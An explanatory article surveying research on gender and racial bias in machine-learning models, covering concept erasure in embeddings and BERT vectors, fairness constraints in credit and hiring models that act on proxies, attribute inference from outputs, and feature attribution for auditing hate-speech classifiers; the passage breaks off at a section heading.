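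In the debiased vectors, women's names also remained closer to family words and men's names to career words. The same pattern held for arts versus mathematics and arts versus science, with women's names closer to the arts words. All three associations were statistically significant, though the arts versus science result was only barely so for the hard-debiased vectors ($p = 0.047$).

So much gender information survived because most words keep the same neighbours after the gender component is subtracted, and a word's gender association can be inferred from its neighbours. Before rescaling, the subtraction changes the similarity of two words, $w \cdot v$, by $(w \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$. For two occupations with the average component of 0.08, the change is 0.0064, on a scale where identical words score 1. Strongly gendered words move more.

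This is good evidence that the vectors still encode gender, but 92.5% is not the share of the bias that survived. The tests use the most extreme words, and some of those are hardly neutral, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding" near the top of the female list. Words that lean the same way can also be similar for reasons other than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "mathematician" and "geometry", which both lean male but would be similar in any case. Vectors must keep similarities like the one between "nurse" and "caregiver" to be useful.

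The tests also involved no decisions about people. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions will learn to favour men, picking up the pattern from words that are only implicitly gendered. Their experiments show that a classifier could do this, but finding out whether it would requires a task that involves decisions about people.

### Predicting a profession from a biography

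The usual task is to predict a person's profession from a short online biography in Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. Each biography has a binary gender label and one of 28 professions. The version in common use has 399,423 biographies, according to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025). Saillenfest and Lemberger represented each biography by a vector from BERT, a widely used language model, and trained a profession classifier on the vectors. A probe recovered gender from the same vectors with 99.4% accuracy.

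The classifier was correct about 80% of the time, but not equally often for women and men. Saillenfest and Lemberger checked equal opportunity by comparing women's and men's true positive rates in each profession, which are the shares of women and men in that profession whom the classifier identified correctly. The root mean square difference across the 28 professions was 15.6 percentage points. Women's advantage had a correlation of 0.84 with their share of the profession, so in male-dominated professions the classifier tended to miss a larger share of women than of men.

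Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a mitigation that looks for gender in the data instead of relying on hand-picked word pairs. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Subtract from every $x$ its component along $w$, so that $x$ becomes $x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
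3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no new classifier does better than guessing the majority group.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) first tests its method, iterative nullspace projection, on word vectors. A linear classifier distinguished male from female words with 100% accuracy before the projections and 49.3% after 35 rounds of them. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0% afterward. The researchers expected this because the method targets only linear classifiers.

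To use the method in a profession classifier, they train the network as usual, freeze everything except the last layer, erase gender from that layer's input vectors, and retrain the layer. They argue that the retrained layer cannot use gender because it is linear.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one direction, the line between the two groups' average vectors, protects against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of removal and disturbs the neighbours of unrelated words less. The 35-round procedure scored better on the name-association test, so the extra rounds evidently removed something more.

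### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why removing one direction is enough. It proves that no linear predictor of group membership can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean vector. The theorem covers all convex losses, including cross-entropy (the penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer) and most others used to train linear probes.

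One direction of the proof takes a few lines. Let the probe's score be $\eta(x) = b + w \cdot x$, let $L$ be the loss, and let $\mu$ be the mean that all groups share. For a convex function, the average of the losses is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality), so within each group $z$

$$E[L(\eta(X), z) \mid Z = z] \;\ge\; L(E[\eta(X) \mid Z = z],\, z) = L(b + w \cdot \mu,\, z)$$

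The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same score, $b + w \cdot \mu$, so the probe does no better than a constant guess when averaged over the groups. Conversely, if the group means differ, a linear probe can get a lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess by adding a small weight in the direction of the difference.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Suppose there are two groups and no coordinate is redundant. With $\delta$ for the difference between the group means, $\mu$ for the overall mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, the formula reduces to

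$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction measures how far $x$ lies towards one group, adjusted for the spread of the data. The formula moves $x$ back by that amount along the line between the means, so it maps either group's mean to $\mu$. Belrose and colleagues prove that no affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that defeats linear probes has a smaller average squared change. Developers can also make affine edits inside a running language model, at one layer or at all of them.

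### Four points that linear erasure misses

Suppose a biography's vector has two coordinates and four kinds of biography are equally common. Women are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and men are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both groups have mean $(0,0)$, so LEACE returns the vectors unchanged. If an auditor trains a linear probe with cross-entropy, it will make the same guess for every biography, with a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ and an accuracy of 50%.

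But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so any probe that can compute this product, including a small neural network, will recover gender perfectly.

A straight line can also do fairly well. A rule that classifies anyone whose coordinates add up to more than 1 as a woman is right 75% of the time. The sums are 2 and −2 for the women and 0 for all the men, so the rule is wrong only about the women at $(-1,-1)$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about loss. If a probe uses the sum minus 1 as its score, its cross-entropy is 0.997, well above 0.693, because it gives the women at $(-1,-1)$ a 95% chance of being men. Training to reduce the loss leads away from this rule, so an auditor who relied on training would never find it.

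The gap between loss and accuracy matters once a model makes decisions. If an employer interviewed everyone with a sum above 1, half the women and none of the men would get interviews, a demographic parity gap of 50 points. Belrose and colleagues list equal means as equivalent to statistical parity for every linear classifier, but in this example parity holds only for the average score, not for the decision to interview. A profession classifier also turns scores into decisions, by picking the profession with the highest score, so its linear last layer can still treat the groups differently when their means are equal.

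Ravfogel and colleagues' accuracy-based definition of guarding is far stricter than it looks. If two groups are equal in size and no linear cut-off beats 50%, every cut-off must select the same share of each group. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two distributions are then identical, so no probe of any kind could tell them apart. But their neural network reached 85.0% accuracy on the edited vectors, using words split evenly between male and female. Some linear cut-off must therefore beat 50% on those vectors, and the 49.3% result shows only that training did not find one.

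Similarly, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the way a linear score ranks people can reveal their gender even when the group means are equal. Suppose every man scores 0, while three-quarters of women score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen woman outranks a randomly chosen man 75% of the time.

The four points also illustrate leakage within a profession. If the first coordinate represents the job, with 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, then the second coordinate determines gender exactly within each profession, but with opposite signs. The two patterns cancel only when the professions are pooled. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this and, in their classification experiments, trained each round's gender classifier on members of a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure across a whole dataset from erasure within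 each class of the task. Equal opportunity compares people within a profession, so erasure across the whole dataset cannot guarantee it.

### Erasing gender from nonlinear probes

To hide gender from every probe, an edit has to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for women and men. Saillenfest and Lemberger try to do this with LEOPARD, which learns a projection that keeps $r$ of BERT's 768 dimensions and discards the rest. Training minimises a distance between the two groups' distributions that is zero only when the distributions are identical. A version that applies LEACE first works better, because the distance does not put enough weight on the groups' means.

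| Vectors | Accuracy of gender probe | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD with 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Random baseline | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 50 dimensions, the probe scored within a point of the baseline, and the profession classifier lost a third of its accuracy. The typical gap in true positive rates fell from 15.6 points to 8.2, and its correlation with the make-up of the profession fell almost to zero.

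The probe's 54.1% accuracy understates how much gender information is left. Saillenfest and Lemberger also report a parity gap, the sum over all 28 professions of the absolute difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier assigns to each. It fell from 0.57 to 0.29. Half of 0.29 is the total variation distance between the two groups' predicted professions, so someone who saw only the predictions could guess gender with about 57% accuracy in a sample with equal numbers of women and men. The vectors must contain at least as much gender information as the predictions computed from them. The probe looks weaker because one gender makes up 53.5% of its data, and evidence too weak to change a guess away from the majority gender doesn't raise plain accuracy.

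Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserve more of the profession. Their encoder compresses a vector $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the gender label together. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code has no need to carry it. A second term in the objective penalises any statistical dependence between $z$ and gender:

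$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - d(z, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{dependence}(z, c)$$

Here $c$ is the gender label, $d$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is independent of $c$, then $z$ keeps as much information about $x$ as any code independent of gender can.

The proof describes an ideal that real training doesn't reach, as the researchers acknowledge. It also assumes that everything worth preserving in a biography is independent of gender, whereas professions are not. The evidence for the method is therefore empirical. They attacked the codes with three kinds of probe beyond the five-layer network in their main results, and ran the same test on vectors for tweets from the corpus that Elazar and Goldberg used:

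| Type of probe | Gender in biographies | Profession | Race in tweets (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6% | 73.3% | 52.9% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 54.3% | 75.4% | 56.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | about 30% | 50.1% |

Profession accuracy on unedited vectors was 80.5%, so erasure lowered it by five to seven points, compared with 14 or more for LEOPARD. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different probes, and Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs. On the tweets, a developer who tried only the neural network would have predicted race barely better than chance, but with nearest neighbours they would have found more than twice as much signal.

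Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence directly, without a probe. They drew 20 separate samples of tweets and checked whether the codes and race labels in each were statistically independent, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. For the mention task, the test rejected independence in none of the samples of 1,000 tweets, four of the samples of 2,000 and 13 of the samples of 5,000. So the codes still encode race, but faintly enough that detecting it takes thousands of examples, which a company with millions of users has.

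How much gender information remains also depends on the language model. At the settings the researchers discuss, a probe could still recover gender with about 57% accuracy from the codes for DeepSeek's vectors and about 63% from the codes for LLaMA's. Both models are newer and larger than BERT.

### When a gender probe measures something else

All of these methods use a probe or a group average to identify what to erase, then use probes to check the result. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object to both uses of probes because a probe picks up any feature that correlates with the attribute as well as the attribute itself. Even when they made the setting as favourable as possible to learning only the attribute's own features, the trained probe still put weight on other features.

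If one coordinate of a biography's vector records gender perfectly and another records whether the person is a nurse, a probe for gender needs only the first. But developers usually penalise large weights, so the probe's predictions never reach complete confidence. As long as most nurses in the data are women, putting a little weight on the nursing coordinate will therefore lower the probe's loss. Removing the probe's direction then removes some information about nursing and leaves some information about gender.

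LEACE uses group averages instead of a probe, but it also removes part of what distinguishes a nurse from a surgeon, because the difference between the average woman's vector and the average man's includes the difference between their jobs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that equalises the means while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. This keeps information useful for the task, but the developer has to know the task in advance.

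The objection means that a gender probe may be accurate partly because it detects profession, just as the group probe on model 1 in the lending example measured qualification. This hardly matters for unedited biographies, since only gender itself could support a score of 99.4%. But a score of 56% could come from leftover gender information or from information about profession that the developer wanted to keep.

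Bias in Bios can also make a method look better than it is, because the task is easy. In 2024 Marks and colleagues used it to demonstrate SHIFT, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which a person can interpret. A researcher looks through the features that most affect a classifier, judges which are irrelevant to the task, and switches those off. They used only nurses and professors, and in the training data gender predicted profession perfectly. A classifier trained on this data was 63% accurate on a test set where gender and profession were unrelated. After SHIFT and some retraining it reached 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

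Much simpler treatments do nearly as well. SHIFT switched off 55 features, which gave 88.5% before retraining. Switching off only the ten in the model's input layer, where features mostly correspond to single words, gives 85.6%. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a new classifier on an early layer gives 93.7%, without interpreting any features. Word deletion gives 86.5% at the layer that Marks and colleagues used.

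None of this shows that SHIFT fails, and it has an advantage over word deletion because a researcher who looks through the features might discover an unsuspected bias. But in this version of the task, a few words carry most of the information about gender, so success is weak evidence that a method can separate gender from profession when the two are more closely linked. The same doubt applies to other erasure methods whose best results come from this dataset.

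### Does debiasing survive fine-tuning?

Developers rarely use a language model's vectors exactly as they come. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own task, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning keeps an erased attribute out. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, tested what happens to a model that someone has debiased beforehand. They compared three treatments of BERT:

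- Counterfactual augmentation trains the model on text with the gendered words swapped, such as "she" for "he".
- Context-debias retrains it so that vectors for words such as "nurse" are at right angles to vectors for gendered words.
- Sent-debias, a descendant of hard debiasing, subtracts a gender subspace from the vector for the whole sentence.

Before any fine-tuning, they trained a probe on vectors for explicitly gendered words and applied it to stereotyped ones such as "receptionist" and "engineer". On untreated BERT, the probe assigned the stereotypical gender 78% of the time. Context-debias reduced this to 62%, but augmentation reduced it only to 75% and Sent-debias to 76%. With Sent-debias, the probe's confidence fell from an average of 20 points away from an even guess to 2 points, while its accuracy barely changed. Sent-debias had shrunk the gender signal without removing it, so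 a later classifier can scale it up again.

They then fine-tuned each model on the biographies of people in 14 professions, the seven with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. They measured the gap in true positive rates between the sexes. They also ran a counterfactual test, in which they swapped the gendered words and names in each biography and recorded how much the predicted probability changed.

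| Model and fine-tuning data | Gap in true positive rates | Average change after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated BERT | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 0.132 | 0.047 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Untreated BERT, gendered words deleted from the data | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Untreated BERT, swapped copies added to the data | 0.122 | 0.008 |

None of the three treatments narrowed the gap by more than a fraction of its margin of error (0.02 to 0.03). The result was the same for ALBERT, a related model. Context-debias had removed the most gender information according to the probe, but its gap after fine-tuning was the largest of all.

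Sent-debias cut the model's use of explicit gender words by 86%, and this reduction survived fine-tuning, probably because the method acts on the sentence vector just before it reaches the classifier. But the gap in true positive rates did not change. The remaining gap must come from other differences between women's and men's biographies, which the swap leaves untouched. Some of these may be proxies for gender and some may be real differences in the work that people describe, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

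Tokpo and colleagues conclude that changes to the fine-tuning data help more than changes to the pretrained model, and they recommend combining the two. The counterfactual test supports this conclusion. In that test, adding swapped copies worked about as well as Sent-debias. The evidence on the gap in true positive rates is weaker. The best result for BERT, from augmentation in both stages, was 0.116, and the difference from 0.135 is no larger than the margins of error. Deleting gendered words, which had been enough to solve the test with nurses and professors, reduced the gap by only one point.

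## Credit and hiring models trained under fairness constraints

Credit and hiring models often work from tables that list each applicant's details, such as income, debts or years of experience. A developer can train such a model for parity by penalising gaps between groups' approval rates. Training requires data on each applicant's group, but the finished model does not, and withholding the group from it seems to avoid disparate treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call this design a disparate learning process. They argue that it leads the model to infer the group from proxies, so people gain or lose according to which group they resemble.

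### Why a parity constraint favours proxies

Suppose a lender's model sees an applicant's features $x$ but not the group $Z$. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that someone with those features is qualified, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the groups' shares of all applicants. The quantity

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{P(Z=A \mid x)}{p_A} - \frac{P(Z=B \mid x)}{p_B}$$

is positive when the features are more typical of group A and negative when they are more typical of group B. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the approval rates of A and B is the average of $D(x)\,\Delta(x)$ over all applicants, where $D(x)$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

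Without a constraint, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose $\eta(x)$ is above ½. If the difference must also be zero, a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ gives the new rule:

$$\text{approve if}\quad \eta(x) > \tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)$$

If group A would otherwise have the higher approval rate, $\lambda$ is positive, and the model raises the cut-off for people who resemble group A and lowers it for people who resemble group B. If the features reveal the group completely, $\Delta(x)$ takes only two values, and the model applies a separate cut-off to each group, as in model 2 of the lending example.

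*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) proves a similar result for models that predict a number, such as a salary. The best prediction under parity depends on $\eta(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$, so it relies on an estimate of the attribute that the model never receives. It can also change the order of people within a group, which the best model with access to the attribute never does. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to models that only need to come close to parity. It also tests a simpler approach, predicting each person's group and applying that group's correction, but the gap remained.

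These theorems describe the most accurate model possible. Whether ordinary training produces the same behaviour is a question for experiments.

### Hair length in a hiring model

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. Past employers had considered only experience. An applicant with nine years of experience had a 5% chance of being hired, and one with twelve years had a 99% chance. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which employers had ignored.

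The researchers then trained a linear classifier on experience and hair length, but not sex, using a published method that limits the correlation between sex and the model's score. The method nearly equalised the hiring rates, with women's at 105% of men's.

In the simulation, men average 6 more years of experience and women's hair averages 9.7 units longer. If the score is $a \times \text{experience} + b \times \text{hair length}$, men therefore lead by $6a - 9.7b$ on average. Training can shrink this lead by reducing $a$, which discards the only useful information, or by raising $b$. The lead disappears when $b$ is about $0.62a$, which makes one unit of hair worth about seven months of experience. A man with 8 years of experience and 15 units of hair would then outrank a woman with 12 years and 5 units.

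In the experiment, the fairness-constrained model helped long-haired applicants of both sexes and hurt short-haired ones. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although the old rule would have hired them. It also hired some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected for having too little experience. The change that brought parity between the sexes therefore disadvantaged some of the best-qualified women.

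Lipton and colleagues concede that few employers would knowingly give a model hair length. But the fairness constraint gives developers a reason to add columns that predict sex and are otherwise irrelevant, because such columns let the model reach parity with less loss of accuracy.

### Admissions, income and credit data

The same researchers next used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained one ordinary model and one under the parity constraint, both without the applicant's sex as an input. A third model predicted sex only weakly from the other columns, such as country and field of interest, with a ranking score of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

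Even this weak signal affected who was admitted. Near the cut-off, the constraint tended to favour applicants whom the third model classified as women and to count against those it classified as men. It rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model, trained on the same biased labels, would have admitted. Only five of them were women whose records looked male. The constraint raised women's admission rate only from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest the method could reach.

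Lipton and colleagues compared the fairness constraint with separate cut-offs for each group on five public datasets. The ratio in the table is one group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other's, so 100% means the rates are equal. The cut-offs in the last column give the same accuracy as the constrained model.

| Prediction and protected attribute | Accuracy, before and after constraint | Ratio, before and after constraint | Ratio with separate cut-offs |
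|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 85% and 85% | 31% and 29% | 53% |
| Subscribing to a bank product, marital status | 89% and 89% | 82% and 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, sex | 82% and 74% | 88% and 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaving, marital status | 87% and 86% | 65% and 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaving, marital status | 80% and 79% | 49% and 84% | 100% |

Separate cut-offs came closer to parity than the constrained models in every row of the table. The credit result overstates their advantage, because the constrained model had lost eight points of accuracy and the cut-offs were allowed to lose as much. The researchers attribute that model's poor performance to approximations in the constraint method. The table doesn't show who gained and lost within each group, so the evidence that constrained models act on proxies comes from the hair-length and admissions experiments.

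### The case for open group cut-offs

Lipton and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants parity should use the protected attribute openly. If a lender has already decided what share of each group to approve, it maximizes accuracy by approving the people in each group who are most likely to be qualified, which it can do by setting a separate cut-off for each group. A group-blind model that approves the same shares but chooses different people must be less accurate.

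Using a separate cut-off for each group preserves the ranking of applicants within that group. A lender can choose the cut-offs so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an approval. Policymakers can also understand two cut-offs more easily than a penalty in a training objective. The scores remain estimates of how likely an applicant is to be qualified.

In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured how much other mitigations change the order within groups by comparing rankings from mitigated and unmitigated neural networks on five datasets. On census income data, adversarial training reversed the order of about one in ten pairs of women and one in ten pairs of men. A method that learns new representations of the data left the order within each sex almost random. On law school data, a third method reversed about 94% of pairs of non-white students. Some of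 the smaller changes may reflect only the randomness of retraining a network, but that cannot explain an almost complete reversal.

Changing the ranking of people within a group can be justified if the records are biased against some members more than others. For example, past managers may have penalised mothers more than other women. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the bias has not changed the order within each group, a developer only needs to set a separate cut-off for each group. The mitigations they tested reorder people without evidence that the bias affected some members of a group more than others.

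The main objection to separate cut-offs is that they invite a legal claim of disparate treatment. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-off scores by race, sex, religion or national origin. Lipton and colleagues reply that a group-blind model can apply separate cut-offs indirectly. If some function $g(x)$ recovers the group $z$ from the other columns $x$, any rule $f(x, z)$ can be rewritten as $f(x, g(x))$, which makes the same decisions without reading $z$. They argue that the rewritten rule should be no less suspect.

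This reply may not help the case for separate cut-offs, because a court could accept it and prohibit both designs. The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to race-neutral steps that aim at racial balance lends some support to that outcome.

In *Assessing the Role of Sensitive Attributes in Adversarial Debiasing*, Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues trained models adversarially on 23 datasets, with and without the protected attribute as an input. Leaving the attribute out raised the average ratio of positive rates from 0.57 to 0.71 and improved predictive performance, but it made little difference on the two credit datasets.

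This doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns the best possible rule and Minatel and colleagues tested one training method at mostly default settings. Their scores are also implausibly high, possibly because the outcomes leaked into the inputs. They report a macro F1 score (which weights both outcomes equally) of 0.99 on the credit card data, while the ordinary classifier in Lipton and colleagues' experiment was 82% accurate on what appear to be the same 30,000 records.

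### Searching for people whom a model treats differently

Approval rates and rankings can miss a model that treats particular applicants very differently depending on their race or sex. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, built a tool called HyFair to find such cases. They applied it to 20 neural networks, 12 that predict income from census data and eight that predict whether a bank's customers will subscribe to a service. These networks do receive protected attributes as inputs. The search has three steps:

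1. A solver takes two copies of the network and gives them the same applicant with different protected attributes. It looks for the largest possible difference between the two scores. If no applicant can produce a difference above 0.05, the network passes.
2. If the solver finds a violation, HyFair tries every combination of protected attributes for that applicant. It sorts the resulting scores into bands 0.05 wide and counts the bands.
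3. It then moves to other applicants in search of a higher count. It sometimes accepts a lower count so as not to get stuck, a technique called simulated annealing.

A network is $k$-discriminant if changing only the protected attributes can spread one applicant's scores across $k$ bands. An ordinary violation has $k = 2$, and the highest possible value is 20. The highest $k$ HyFair found was between 16 and 20 for every census network and between 6 and 9 for the six bank networks it searched.

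Akash and colleagues then tried to repair these 18 networks by retraining them on the violations they had found, which is a different mitigation from a parity constraint. They also derived rules describing the applicants with the highest counts, so that a network could refuse to score them. The table shows how many networks had fewer violations than before and how many had a higher maximum $k$.

| Mitigation | Census networks (12): fewer violations, higher maximum | Bank networks (6): fewer violations, higher maximum |
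|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 and 4 | 4 and 2 |
| Retraining and refusal rules | 9 and 4 | 5 and 2 |
| Refusal rules alone | 11 and 0 | 6 and 0 |

Plain retraining reduced violations but raised the maximum in only three of the 18 networks, although the researchers describe this combination as common. In one bank network, violations fell from 1,608 to 264 while the maximum rose from 6 to 9. In another three networks, violations and the maximum both rose. Six census networks already had a maximum of 20, which could not rise further. Refusal rules lowered the maximum every time, but someone still has to decide about the applicants whom the network refuses to score.

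The maximum $k$ is also an imperfect measure of harm. If an applicant's score is either 0.1 or 0.9 depending on race, $k$ is only 2, yet the decision probably changes. Scores spread between 0 and 0.5 could give $k = 10$ without changing any decision. A pass from the solver isn't conclusive either. Akash and colleagues treated two bank networks as certified fair, although an older tool, Fairify, had found violations in both.

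The search would also miss the dependence in the hair-length model. That model does not use the applicant's sex as an input, so changing sex alone cannot change its score. To detect the dependence, an auditor would also have to change hair length, which requires knowing that hair length is a proxy for sex.

### Guessing the group from the output

Parity training makes it harder to guess someone's group from the model's output. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) study an attacker who sees only the output and tries to infer race or sex. They measure success by balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy in the two groups, which is 50% for random guessing.

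If the output is a yes-or-no decision, the attacker has only four fixed strategies: always guess A, always guess B, guess A for approvals and B for refusals, or do the reverse. The first two have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The third has

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(D=1 \mid Z=A) + P(D=0 \mid Z=B)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + P(D=1 \mid Z=A) - P(D=1 \mid Z=B)\right]$$

The fourth gives the same expression with the groups swapped, so the attacker's best balanced accuracy is ½(1 + demographic parity gap). The attacker can reach 60% when the gap is 20 points, but only 50% when it is zero. For numerical scores, they prove that no attacker can beat 50% if and only if the scores are independent of the group.

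Equalised odds gives weaker protection because it still allows a parity gap, equal to the difference between the true and false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the groups' base rates. An attacker therefore does better than chance whenever the base rates differ and the model's predictions are informative.

Aalmoes and colleagues tested whether a model's outputs reveal race and sex when neither is an input, using census, criminal justice and health records and photographs of faces. Before mitigation, an attacker could infer sex from the census model's scores with 68% balanced accuracy and race with 61%. They then tried adversarial training, with an adversary that reads the model's output, and a constraint method that combines several classifiers to reach parity. Both reduced the attacker's balanced accuracy to about 50%. The constraint method lowered the model's accuracy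 by 15% on the census data and 5% on the health records.

These results are compatible with the failure of adversarial training on tweets, where the probes read the internal representation instead of the output.

A model can hire women and men at equal rates and still rely on proxies for sex. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and that 20 of the women and 50 of the men have long experience. The model hires everyone with long experience and anyone else with long hair. The long-hair rule adds 40 of the other 80 women and 10 of the other 50 men, for a total of 60 women and 60 men. Someone who sees only the decisions learns nothing about an applicant's sex, because hair length exactly offsets the difference in experience.

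An attacker who also knows the applicants' experience can guess their gender more accurately. Of the 50 less experienced people the model hires, 40 are women, so guessing "woman" is right 80% of the time. Without the decisions, the same guess about less experienced applicants would be right only 62% of the time. An auditor who could edit the model's inputs would find the proxy directly, because changing hair length reverses the decision for all 130 less experienced applicants.

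## Hate-speech and face classifiers checked with feature attributions

In a table of job applicants, an auditor can change one column, such as hair length, and see whether the decision changes. Comments and photographs have no named columns, so the auditor must first work out which words or pixels matter. Feature attribution helps by scoring how much each word or pixel contributed to an output. Let $f(x)$ be the output for an input $x$ with features $x_i$. Three common scores are:

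- Gradient: $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly.
- Integrated gradients: the average gradient on a straight path from a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, to the real input, multiplied by the feature's distance from the baseline: $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$.
- Occlusion: the drop in the output when the auditor removes or masks the feature.

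Plain gradients can miss important features. If the output rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is zero when the feature equals 2, even though the feature produced the whole output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attribute the whole output to the feature.

Occlusion is easiest to see with a three-word comment. Imagine a classifier that gives "Muslims love football" a 30% probability of being toxic:

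| Word removed | Probability of toxicity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslims" | 10% | 20 points |
| "love" | 35% | −5 points |
| "football" | 28% | 2 points |

The 20 points on "Muslims" measure the effect of deleting the word, so they could reflect bias against Muslims or a reaction to any mention of religion. A counterfactual test would distinguish the two by replacing the word with the name of another religious group. If the classifier gives 12% for "Christians" and 24% for "Jews", the average is 18%, and the comment about Muslims scores 12 points higher. If it gives 30% for all three, it treats the groups alike, yet the attribution is still 20 points. A classifier can also behave unfairly when attribution is low.

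### Attribution on identity words

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how well attribution tracks unfairness in hate-speech classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three larger language models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). The comments came from two public datasets and mentioned race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They excluded comments with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

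They measured unfairness with the same kind of swap as in the football example. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the predicted label and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten to mention group $g'$, then

$$\text{unfairness}(x) = \left|\,f(x) - \text{average of } f(x^{(g')}) \text{ over the other groups}\,\right|$$

For each comment, they also took the largest attribution, positive or negative, on any identity word. They then correlated the two numbers separately for each group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute values of the correlations. The table gives the results for race in the Civil Comments dataset for some of the 16 attribution methods. Attention scores are the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words.

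| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The last two rows combine the same gradients in different ways. A language model represents each word by many numbers, and each number has its own gradient. Positive and negative gradients cancel in the mean but not in the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. For example, gradients of 3 and −3 have a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 4.2.

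A correlation of 0.66 means attribution accounts for roughly 44% of the variation in unfairness, while 0.32 means about 10%. Even the weaker correlation was useful for sorting predictions. When Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions by the gradient L2 score, average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. When they instead prompted Qwen3-4B with a question about whether bias had influenced its answers, the output was "yes" for only 86 of the 4,000, and those predictions were less unfair on average than the rest.

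Some of this success may come from the model's confidence. When a model gives a label a probability close to 1, swapping a word barely changes that probability, and its gradients are small. The score may therefore flag uncertain predictions as well as biased ones. Occlusion also has a built-in advantage, since masking an identity word is similar to swapping it.

An auditor with a list of identity words can run the counterfactual swap test instead of using attribution. One advantage of attribution is that it still works when the list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with attribution scores for only five pronouns, while still measuring unfairness with 222 words per gender, and detection hardly changed.

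### Testing models trained to rely less on identity words

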